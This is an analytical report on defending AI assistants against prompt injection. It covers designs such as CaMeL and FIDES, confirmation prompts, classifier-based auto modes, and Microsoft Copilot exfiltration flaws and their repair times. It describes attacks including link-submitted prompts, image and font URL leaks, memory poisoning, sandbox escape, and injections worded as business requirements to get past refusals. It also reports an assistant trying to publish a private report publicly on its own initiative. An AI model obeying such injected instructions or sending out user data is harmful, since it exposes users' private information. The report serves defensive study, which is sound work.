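Deciding which connections are necessary takes continuing work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Lists of allowed domains are also too coarse for sites that hold both private and public material. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case, with no attacker, in which a report failed to upload to a company drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A company that keeps its private code on such a site has to allow the site's domain, which would also let the report through. Anthropic's tool now checks whether the specific destination is public or private.

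### Giving the assistant less to steal

An injected instruction usually works with the user's access, so an attacker can reach whatever the assistant can open for that user. In Microsoft 365, administrators can attach sensitivity labels to files and use Purview, Microsoft's data-governance service, to control which data Copilot uses. A Purview policy can also prevent Copilot from summarising files with certain labels. If Copilot never reads a company's merger plans, a malicious email cannot make it leak them. But the control protects only correctly labelled files, and employees lose Copilot's help with the documents where they might want it most.

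Microsoft also advises developers to give an agent as few privileges as its task needs and to remove each privilege after use. An assistant summarising a conversation needs to read it but doesn't need to send anything. If the assistant has no tool for sending messages, an injection in the conversation can't misuse one.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of this idea on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, with GPT-4o as the model. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded, compared with 20 when the model first had to give up every tool the user's task did not require. The remaining attacks presumably used tools the tasks did require, such as the email-sending tool when the user asks for an email to be sent.

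### Keeping outside text away from the choice of action

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees. An example from the Google DeepMind researchers who built CaMeL shows how several of the designs differ. Willison (2025) reproduces it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. Suppose an attacker has added an instruction to those notes.

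An ordinary agent reads the notes before it chooses its next action, so injected text can direct it to use any of its tools, for example to forward or delete the whole inbox.

In the plan-then-execute design, the model commits to a list of steps before it reads any documents, such as opening the notes, fetching one document and sending one email. Text injected into the notes can't add a step, but it can still change which document is sent and who receives it, because the plan takes both details from the notes. If the user types the recipient's address herself, the plan fixes the recipient, and an attacker can change only the email's contents.

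Willison's 2023 proposal, the dual LLM pattern, divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but never sees the notes. A quarantined model reads the notes and has no tools. Ordinary software stores what the quarantined model finds under names such as `$address`, which the privileged model can pass along without reading the contents. This keeps the attacker's words away from the privileged model. But the quarantined model can still return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the privileged model will send the document there. Willison credits the DeepMind researchers with finding this flaw.

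CaMeL adds a check on where each value came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a program, which for this request would look roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

A special interpreter runs the program line by line and records the origin of every value. At the last line, its records show that `address` came from the notes, which the attacker could have edited. The interpreter then applies a rule for sending email, which might allow known addresses and require the user's approval for any other. In that case, the email to the attacker isn't sent unless she approves it. A rule can also block sending the document to anyone who doesn't already have permission to read it.

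The check covers permissions but not whether the notes are true. If the injected text names the wrong document and Bob is allowed to read it, CaMeL will send it to him.

The map-reduce pattern, another of the six designs, would have suited the bakery chain whose buyer compared flour suppliers. In this pattern, a separate isolated model reads each document and may return only something narrow, such as a number. Each model would have reported one mill's price, and ordinary software would have sorted the prices. The mill's hidden line about being the best-value supplier would not have reached the comparison. The mill could still have tricked the model reading its document into reporting a false price, but it could have achieved the same thing by listing a false price.

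Some requests are harder to plan in advance because the next step depends on what a document contains. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft give the example of a user who asks the assistant to check her latest emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to her calendar. Their system, FIDES, labels all data as trusted or untrusted and hides the untrusted emails from the planner. A quarantined model then answers one yes-or-no question about the emails. The planner reads that answer, which is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and names, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. An attacker can still add a bogus meeting to the calendar, but can't do much else.

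### What these designs cost

The simplest way to apply the principle is to block risky actions as soon as an agent has read untrusted text, but a product restricted this way would fail too often to have many users. When Costa and colleagues did this to an ordinary agent, it completed 37% of office tasks, down from 75%, and 20% of tasks in Slack, a workplace chat service, down from 93%.

FIDES recovers some of this loss, because the planner can keep acting if it hasn't read the untrusted text. With the rules in force, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using o1, a model that reasons at greater length. The basic agent was evidently working under the same rules, since it completed far more tasks without them. No attack that broke the rules succeeded, but the researchers did not count attacks that changed the wording of a text without leaking data or altering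 the agent's steps, which is roughly what the mill's line did.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that require several agents to work together. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and 13.4 points across the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This is partly because the planner has to write its program before it sees what any tool returns. The researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

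On a second set of tasks, which included attacks, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test could not measure any added protection for that model. The researchers warn that this perfect score may reflect the attacks in the test more than the model's resistance, since stronger adaptive attacks have had some success against every frontier model in a large trial.

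All the attacks that still got through CaMeL used the same gap. One agent read untrusted text and included it in a message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions. In a demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and an instruction hidden in the applicant database made the second agent also email the summary to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by having agents pass instructions and data separately. No attacks succeeded after that, but scores on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average.

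These figures probably understate the burden on a real company, because the researchers ran CaMeL without any rules about who may receive what. Somebody has to write and update those rules. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he struggles with such policies himself and is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about them.

Commercial assistants seem to use a different approach. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and tested five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four of the five relied at least partly on frequent requests for the user's approval. Products that reduced the number of requests tended to have another AI model review actions, with little explanation of how it decided. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, offered no way to set permissions for the remote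 browser it controls. All five are closed products, so they could be using designs like CaMeL without outsiders being able to tell. Microsoft now recommends information-flow control, which includes FIDES, to developers who build their own agents, and describes its own research in this area as a foundation for its next generation of defences.

### Asking the user first

Action confirmation means asking the user to approve a step before the assistant takes it. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft calls this kind of check the last line of defence.

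A confirmation prompt can interrupt only what the product treats as an action. When an answer contains an image whose address holds stolen text, the browser sends out that text by fetching the image as it draws the page. This happens before the user reads the first line, and without the assistant asking to send anything. The product could ask before loading any image, as some email programs do, but the user would see an address full of encoded characters and have no way to judge it. Blocking unknown domains is the better defense in this case.

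The vendor has to choose which actions require the user's approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest requiring it for any consequential action in an email assistant, including sending invitations and moving or deleting messages. They warn against exempting internal mail. Data would still stay inside the company, but an attacker could use the exemption to send a coworker a message that appears to come from the user and asks the coworker to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.

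If an assistant asks users to confirm every action, they stop reading the prompts. CaMeL's rule for sending email is a useful compromise because it requires confirmation only when the recipient's address is not a known, trusted one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on such requests, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and that irreversible actions could require a stronger warning or a second confirmation.

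The wording of the prompt also matters. Suppose the bakery's buyer asks her assistant to thank the mill for its price list, and an instruction in the list makes the assistant attach the chain's comparison of all its suppliers. A vague prompt would say:

> The assistant is about to send an email. Allow?

She did ask for an email, so she will probably agree. An informative prompt for the same email would say:

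> Send this email to the mill's sales office, outside your company? You asked the assistant to "thank the mill for its price list." After reading the price list, the assistant attached supplier-comparison.xlsx, a file made from the confidential quotes of four other suppliers. Your request did not mention an attachment.

The recipient is correct in both versions, so a confirmation prompt that showed only the recipient would not have helped. The buyer needs to see what data would be sent and where the instruction to send it came from.

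The software that sends the email, not the model, should supply these facts, because an injected instruction can make the model describe the attachment as a thank-you card. The software must also ask the user again if anything changes after approval. The last line of the prompt is the hardest to produce. Any log can show that the assistant read the price list before it added the attachment, but only a system that tracks where data came from, as CaMeL and FIDES do, can provide much information about how the two are connected.

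Even a careful user with a good confirmation prompt can miss some leaks. An injected instruction can make the assistant hide data in an email as non-printing characters, though the product can remove those before showing the draft. Some interfaces also make review harder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that checking an email by voice, for instance on a smartwatch, is much more burdensome than reading it on a desktop computer.

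### How often people approve what they should refuse

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better confirmation prompts lead to better decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but an injected note makes the agent copy the full invoices into the file. The file name and recipient look right. Eighty volunteers each saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

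| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

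More information clearly went with fewer mistakes, but the benefit of arranging it well is less certain. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated effect of this last step ranged from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even the best prompt failed in almost a quarter of cases. The volunteers had no other work to do, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. At work, nearly every request is legitimate, so people have less reason to be suspicious.

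The better prompts also take twice as long to answer as the vague one. Answering fifty of them a day at 33 seconds each would take about 28 minutes, so a vendor can practically show them only for a few actions.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. No attacker was involved, and some of the extra actions were fairly innocent. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of those seven actions. Of these participants, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it read private messages, and 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

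Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and when the assistant did ask, they approved 66.8% of the extra actions. They saw fewer prompts than the first group (an average of 10.9 instead of 18) but stopped fewer of the extra actions. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison, but it still gives some support to Willison's worry about systems that depend on users' policies.

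The largest numbers come from Anthropic, which published them in August 2026 to support a change to Claude Code. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that alone doesn't show whether they read them, because most prompts concern harmless commands. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

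These testers were not risking their own files, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. But the decline over a session fits the accounts of practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*, who described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time, particularly under pressure to finish. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that the user's review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do, as also happens with setup scripts like the one in Tenable's attack.

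### Replacing the reviewer

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. In its auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. In the test with paid testers, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

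Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps. Anthropic was testing its own product to justify this change, though outside firms did some of the work. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, wrote attacks to get past the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

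Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none worked. Without auto mode or other added safeguards, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, so most of the protection came from the models. The attacks had also been tuned to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who could practise against auto mode might succeed more often, as attackers have against other classifiers.

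Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. It also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, but they evidently read them. Under plan-then-execute, a product could ask the user to approve the plan before the model reads any outside text, and ask again only when that text supplies something important, such as the address a file will be sent to.

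## How long did Copilot fixes take, and did they last?

In the year and a half after EchoLeak became public, outside researchers published six more sets of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products. Microsoft fixed them all, taking about one to eight months where the dates are known. The fixes seem to have held against the attacks they were made for, but new attacks then got data out by similar routes, sometimes within weeks.

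The table gives the number of days from report to fix in brackets. This is a range where only the month or period of the report is known.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Published by finder | What failed | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt (consumer Copilot) | 31 Aug 2025 | 13 Jan 2026 (135) | 14 Jan 2026 | A link could submit a prompt, and a leak check covered only the first web request | Not described |
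| Copirate 365, memory (both products) | Oct 2025 | 6 Dec 2025 (36–66) | 2026 | A document could write to Copilot's long-term memory | Probably training and input filtering |
| Copirate 365, data leak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | 16 Oct 2025 | 5 Mar 2026 (140) | 2026 | A preview pane loaded fonts from outside sites | Not described |
| CoSnitch (consumer Copilot) | Dec 2025 | 18 Aug 2026 (230–260) | 18 Aug 2026 | A link could run a prompt, Copilot could send data to any web address, and a web page could write to memory | Not described |
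| ChatMate, sandbox (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | 10 Feb 2026 | 19 Mar 2026 (37) | 30 Jul 2026 | Code in the sandbox could gain full control of it | Closed the privilege flaw |
| ChatMate, host machine | 10 Feb 2026 | Mid-Apr 2026 (about 64) | 30 Jul 2026 | An internal Azure service let code escape to the machine underneath | Closed the escape route |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Unknown | By 4 Jun 2026 | Jun 2026 | A link could submit a prompt, an image loaded too early, and Bing fetched an outside address | Not described |
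| ReLeak, sandbox (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | 29 Jul–20 Aug 2026 | 17 Sep 2026 (28–50) | 3 Dec 2026 | Code in the sandbox could reach the internet | Not described |
| ReLeak, documents | 29 Jul–20 Aug 2026 | 11 Nov 2026 (83–105) | 3 Dec 2026 | A background service opened links in files that Copilot had written | Not described |
| ReLeak, images | 29 Jul–20 Aug 2026 | 15 Nov 2026 (87–109) | 3 Dec 2026 | Bing fetched an image address containing stolen data | Not described |

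Some of these dates are firmer than others. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, by Johann Rehberger, and Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) both end with the finder's own timeline. *Reprompt* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, confirms the patch but gives no date for the report, so the figure of 135 days relies on Harper's *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed*. For CoSnitch, Varonis gives only the month it reported the flaw.

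SearchLeak's repair time can't be calculated. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, describes the flaw as fully mitigated, so it was fixed by that date, but the advisory gives no start date to measure from. For ReLeak, Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* gives the period in which the finders made their three reports, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) gives the date of each fix.

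### Where the time went

Customers don't have to wait to install server-side fixes, but Rehberger's timeline on Embrace The Red suggests that this saves less time than one might expect. Microsoft confirmed that it could reproduce his data leak 27 days after he reported it, and paid him a bounty on day 62. The rollout was under way on day 132, and Microsoft closed the case on day 140, so delivery took little more than a week. Outsiders can't see what work Microsoft did in the ten weeks between the bounty and the rollout.

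Rehberger also extended his finding while Microsoft was working on it. Four days after his first report, he realised that the content security policy differed between the places where Copilot appears. A month later he sent Microsoft a version of the attack that planted a lasting instruction in Copilot's memory. A fix that had to work in Word, Excel and their web versions probably took longer than a fix to a single page would have.

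Nine of the ten fixes in the table have usable dates. Four took less than 70 days, and three took more than 130. The other two, both from ReLeak, took about three months. A strict 90-day deadline would have expired before Microsoft finished at least three of the nine.

Three of the four quickest repairs were to the sandbox where Copilot runs code or the machine that hosts it. These may have been quick because engineers can reproduce such faults every time and give them to the team that owns the component. Severity may also have sped up the repairs. Rubrik, another data-security company, received $48,000 for the escape to the host machine, well above the $30,000 maximum in Microsoft's bounty programme for consumer Copilot. There are too few cases to tell how much each factor mattered.

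CoSnitch took the longest to fix. Lutra Security's *Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that Microsoft reserved a CVE number for it on 21 January 2026. Microsoft had evidently begun to treat CoSnitch as a vulnerability by then, but took another 209 days to ship the patches.

In its advisory, Microsoft credits three people with finding CoSnitch: one at Varonis, one at Microsoft and one with no listed employer. Microsoft doesn't say there when each found it or whether they worked separately. If they did, an attacker could have found it too, and each extra month the fix took gave attackers more time to do so. Microsoft marks the flaw as not exploited, and Varonis saw no evidence of an attack.

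### Links that type for the user

Varonis found three of the six, and all three began with a link to a genuine Microsoft site. Many AI products let a web address contain a question, which the page puts in the chat box. In Reprompt, consumer Copilot also submitted the question, as though the user had pressed Enter. The attacker's text arrived as the user's own request, so defences that mark or screen outside documents would have had no document to examine.

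Copilot had a check against leaking data through web requests. When the researchers told it to fetch an address containing a secret phrase, it removed the phrase from the first request. They then told it to do everything twice, and the second request included the phrase. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to the first request to save time. After that, the attacker's server could answer each request with a new instruction, so nobody could tell from the original link what Copilot would later reveal. The exchange continued even if the victim closed the chat.

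By the time of Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), a question in the link only filled the chat box, and the user had to press Enter to run it. But adding an undocumented setting to the link made Copilot run the question immediately. The researchers learned about the setting from Copilot's explanation of why such an attack was impossible.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before Microsoft had finished fixing Reprompt. If that report covered the undocumented setting, as Varonis's account implies, Microsoft already knew about it when it fixed Reprompt in January, and left that route open for up to seven more months.

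SearchLeak used the same kind of link as Reprompt, but against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product. Varonis had correctly written in January that Reprompt did not affect that product, but an employer could easily have taken this as reassurance about the whole technique. In June Microsoft published a critical advisory for SearchLeak. Taler (2026) reports in *SearchLeak* that the attack could take login codes, emails and meeting details. The Next Web points out that ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to flag the link because it led to microsoft.com.

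The recurring flaw that is hardest to excuse is letting a link submit a prompt. Microsoft can prevent this by requiring the user to press Enter in every Copilot product, which doesn't take a model that can recognise an injection. Users would lose a little convenience and might still press Enter without reading, but the attack would no longer run silently after one click, because victims would be shown its text first.

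### The same exits, reopened

Rehberger writes on Embrace The Red that a vendor can realistically enforce rules on only one of Willison's three conditions for data theft, the channel to the outside. This is why most fixes block a channel through which data could leave.

Sorting the attacks by that channel shows how few kinds there are:

| How the data got out | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Copilot itself requested an outside web address | Reprompt, CoSnitch |
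| Another Microsoft service requested the address | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak (images and documents) |
| The user's browser or Office program loaded it | Copirate 365 |
| Code got out of the sandbox | ChatMate, ReLeak (sandbox) |

The second row shows the clearest repetition. In SearchLeak, Bing relayed the stolen data, as a Teams service had in EchoLeak. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes an image that loaded while the answer was still appearing and whose address led to Bing's Search by Image feature. Bing then contacted the attacker. Microsoft announced the SearchLeak fix on 4 June 2026. Between eight and eleven weeks later, the ReLeak team reported another leak through Bing. Infosecurity Magazine names only Bing, so this leak may have used a different feature, but the mistake is of the same kind.

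Copirate 365 shows how a filter for one type of content can miss a similar type. In September or October 2025, Rehberger noticed that Copilot could display a small web page inside a chat. The display removed ordinary images but allowed style sheets, which control a page's appearance and can also load files. He asked Copilot to write a page that used as many methods as possible to load something from outside, and one of them, a background image, worked. The content security policy limited where images could come from but had looser limits for fonts, so he put the stolen text in the address of a font.

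The user would normally have had to open the preview by hand. Rehberger avoided this step by including an instruction in the injected text for Copilot to open it.

He also looked at the permitted sites. Some entries covered web addresses that Microsoft's customers can control. Others were for test versions of products, and a few contained what looked like individual employees' usernames. Because the lists differed between Word, Excel, SharePoint and other products, blocking a route for data to leave one product did not ensure that it was blocked in the others. This is good evidence against relying on such a policy as the main barrier, although it comes from one researcher's inspection and Microsoft may have cleaned up the lists since.

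New features also create ways to leak data that no earlier fix could have covered. Late in 2025 Microsoft gave the Copilot in its Edge browser a tool for opening web pages. Rehberger used it to send out everything that Copilot remembered about the user. He thinks that before adding the tool, Microsoft may already have fixed the flaw that let a document write to consumer Copilot's memory.

### Three times in the sandbox

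Copilot writes and runs Python code for jobs such as analysing a spreadsheet or building a chart. In April 2025 the Dutch company Eye Security found that it could run commands with system-level access in the environment where Copilot runs this code. Windows Report's *Security Flaw in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise Let Attackers Run Code, Now Patched* (2025) says that Microsoft rated the flaw a medium risk and paid nothing.

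ChatMate went further ten months later. Hidden text in a Word document made Copilot run the attacker's code in the sandbox. Ordinary code could edit a startup script that ran with full privileges, which gave the attacker control of the sandbox. From there, an unprotected Azure service let the code reach the host machine, which had an internet connection. The attacker could then send prompts to the victim's Copilot, read the complete answers and decide what to ask next.

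Rubrik Zero Labs lists five faults behind the attack, including a missing login check and a service that accepted file paths it should have refused. All five are conventional mistakes in Azure, and some also affected customers who had never used Copilot. The list leaves out two other problems. Copilot followed instructions in the hidden text, and the check meant to stop it from running suspicious code let the researchers' code through when they presented it as a speed test. Microsoft's fixes closed the way out of the sandbox, but a document might still be able to start code inside it.

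The third case, in ReLeak, is puzzling. When Rubrik tested the sandbox's network early in 2026, all its direct attempts to reach outside addresses timed out. That summer, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), researchers connected directly to the internet after telling Copilot to remove the settings that sent traffic through an intermediary, even though Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. Either the sandbox had changed in between, or the two teams tested different versions of it. If it had changed, the block no longer worked by summer, and only someone who repeated the earlier test would have noticed.

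### EchoLeak and ReLeak

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, is the best available test of whether Microsoft's defences improved, because the same research group returned to the same product. The group, Aim Labs, became Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025.

Like EchoLeak, ReLeak began with an email that the victim never had to open, and Microsoft's filter for cross-prompt injection again failed to stop the attack. Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one worded as a routine business requirement for completing the user's task. EchoLeak's email had also looked like ordinary office correspondence.

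The exits differed more, with one in EchoLeak and three in ReLeak that worked independently. One of ReLeak's exits worked even after the conversation ended. Copilot saved a document containing a link, and a Microsoft service that processes stored files later opened the link. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, but they did not demonstrate all three exits working together.

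News accounts disagree about some details. TechRadar says Teams fetched the images in ReLeak, whereas Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico name Bing. TechRadar also reports that Microsoft introduced its content security policy after EchoLeak, but Ravia's account of EchoLeak shows that the policy already existed, since the attack had to get around it. ReLeak therefore bypassed a policy that had already been bypassed once, which suggests less progress than if the policy had been new.

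Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Fixes did get faster, though: EchoLeak took about five months to fix, while the slowest ReLeak fix took at most three and a half. Infosecurity Magazine says Microsoft responded promptly. Copilot had also gained abilities since early 2025, so its defenders had more to protect.

Microsoft's standard, set before ReLeak, is that a prompt injection can succeed without harming the customer, so a model following instructions in a malicious email doesn't prove failure. Copilot failed that standard in ReLeak because the data could leave. Cato's criticism is therefore justified by Microsoft's own standard, at least for the leak through images, which repeated a type of mistake that Microsoft had already fixed twice.

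Researchers also seem to be getting faster at finding these flaws. EchoLeak took about three months of reverse engineering. For ReLeak, the team used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts. Varonis and Rehberger both got useful leads by questioning Copilot. Attackers can use the same methods, so a three-month repair leaves them more time to exploit a flaw than it used to.

### Repairs at other companies

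OpenAI's ChatGPT has a similar history. The security company Radware reported an attack called ShadowLeak and later a variant, ZombieAgent. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), ZombieAgent gives ChatGPT a list of ready-made web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT spells out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses in order.

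An obvious way to fix an ordinary leak is to stop the assistant from adding private data to a web address. ZombieAgent gets around that rule because ChatGPT never alters an address. The rule would still have helped somewhat, since it makes theft much slower. An image address can carry 1,000 encoded characters in one request, whereas ZombieAgent sends one character per request and needs 1,000 requests for an email of that length. A vendor could notice or limit that many requests, but a six-digit login code needs only six.

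Google and OpenAI have a stronger check, which Embrace The Red recommends to Microsoft. Their assistants open an address without asking the user only if it already appears in a search index of public pages. An address that contains a stolen paragraph is new, so it won't be in the index. Rehberger thinks Copilot does not yet use this method, which might have stopped several of the leaks in the table. He also says it isn't a complete fix, and two and a half years earlier he had described ways to leak small amounts of data past such checks. For example, an attacker might be able to spell out text by having the assistant open a series of public pages, one for each character.

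The quickest fix on record was also for ChatGPT. OpenAI fixed flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of a report from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. Microsoft took at least 230 days to fix CoSnitch. The ChatGPT flaws may have been simpler to fix, and a government tester can probably reach the right engineers more easily than a stranger can. Still, the ChatGPT case shows that flaws in hosted AI products don't always take months to fix. A vendor can also switch off the affected feature on the first day and build a better fix afterwards.

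### How many failures prove a fix?

A retest needs many attempts when an attack rarely works, because the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the attack's success rate. If the attack succeeds on 1% of attempts, a tester needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A tester who makes only 20 attempts has an 82% chance of missing the flaw.

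The same formula works backwards. If *n* attempts all fail, the highest success rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Attempts, all failed | Success rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

An attack that works 3% of the time can still fail 100 tests in a row. If an outsider emailed it to 1,000 employees whose assistants all read the message, about 30 attempts would succeed, so a large employer needs a longer test than a small one.

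These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but attempts that reuse the same email often aren't. A classifier may give the same text the same score every time. If it blocks that text, the other 298 attempts add almost no evidence.

Varying the wording helps, but it changes the arithmetic. A tester who writes 20 versions of an email and tries each 15 times makes 300 attempts, but only 20 observations if the classifier always makes the same decision about each version. Even if all 20 fail, about 14% of such versions could still get through. Trying 300 versions once each would be a better test for the same effort, and a language model can write them. Even then, the result applies to versions like those tested, and someone who studies the defence may write something quite different.

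Rehberger ran into this problem when he retested Copilot before his talk. He had once got it to reveal its system prompt by asking for the text in German, but that no longer worked. Copilot also refused to list its tools, yet it wrote their names into an XML document (a structured text format) when he asked. Microsoft doesn't treat this small leak as a vulnerability, but a tester who had only repeated the German request would have recorded a successful fix.

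A successful retest can also leave it unclear what was fixed. Copilot consistently blocked the file that Rehberger had used against Edge, and Microsoft told him that it could no longer reproduce the attack either. He infers that Microsoft had added an input filter. Such a filter would block his file but leave the page-opening tool unchanged, so anyone whose text passed the filter could still use it. Microsoft could test for this by switching off the filter on an internal copy and checking whether the data still gets out. Outside researchers can't do this, so Microsoft would have to publish the result.

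Test results also go out of date, because Microsoft can change the model or the list of permitted sites without telling anyone. A protection on the sandbox's network may have disappeared this way. Vendors could keep every reported attack and rerun them all, with new variations, before each release. Programmers routinely do this for ordinary bugs and call it regression testing.

### Attacks that outlast the repair

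Two of the six findings, Copirate 365 and CoSnitch, involved Copilot's long-term memory, the notes it keeps about a user and consults in later conversations. Rehberger hid an instruction in a biography of Albert Einstein. When a user asked for a summary and then answered a harmless question at the end of it, Copilot saved the instruction. From then on, if the user typed a password into any conversation, Copilot tried to send the password to Rehberger's server.

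Microsoft told Rehberger it had fixed the memory flaws in both products by 6 December 2025. He had used an uploaded file. That month, Varonis reported that a web page could write to consumer Copilot's memory if a user asked for a summary of the page. The two results suggest Microsoft had blocked one source of injected text and missed another, though Varonis may have sent its report before the December fix.

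Blocking new instructions from Copilot's memory does not remove those already stored there. Varonis says a planted memory survives a password change and remains until the user deletes it by hand. Microsoft tells users in its CoSnitch advisory that they don't need to do anything. That is true for the patch, but the advisory doesn't mention memories that an attacker might have planted earlier. Anyone who used Copilot to summarise unfamiliar web pages before 18 August 2026 has good reason to check its memory settings.

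It would be hard to find out afterwards whether this happened to anyone. According to Microsoft's documentation from April 2026, quoted by Rehberger, memory actions leave no entries in the audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot. A finding of "no evidence of exploitation" is therefore less reassuring for attacks on memory than for attacks that leave a record.

### Which cases become public

These six findings are a biased sample of Copilot's flaws, mainly because they leave out the ones Microsoft hasn't fixed yet. Researchers usually publish after a flaw is fixed, so the flaws that take longest to fix are missing from any list until then. The table above would have left out CoSnitch, which took the longest to fix, if it had been compiled in July 2026. Average repair times based on published cases will therefore tend to be too short.

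Many repaired flaws also get little attention. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and *CVE-2026-26164 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* record two more that required no action from customers, and neither is among the named attacks here. Flaws that Microsoft's own staff find and fix may leave no public trace. Those could well have the shortest repair times, so including them would lower the average.

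The sample doesn't show whether Copilot is less safe than its rivals. Researchers have good reasons to examine Copilot, because many companies use it and Microsoft pays for some reports. If nobody examines a product, its flaws go unreported.

Most of the finders also sell security products. Varonis ends its articles by offering a demonstration. Cato sells protection and testing for AI agents. Rubrik sponsored the Security Weekly podcast's interview about ChatMate. Such companies benefit from giving attacks memorable names and frightening descriptions. Varonis, for example, introduced Reprompt as a way to steal users' "darkest secrets". They also benefit from being first. Rubrik presents ChatMate as the first public example of a new class of attack, though it acknowledges that Reprompt's method of control was closely related.

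The security companies' commercial interest is a reason to doubt their dramatic wording more than the dates they report. Microsoft assigned CVE numbers to several of these flaws and credited Varonis by name for CoSnitch, so the finders did not invent them. Rehberger's post, which advertises no product, describes the same pattern of weak controls on outgoing data and slow repairs. Commercial interest probably has more influence on what researchers look for, since a company that sells data protection has much more reason to look for dramatic thefts than to check whether last year's fix still works.

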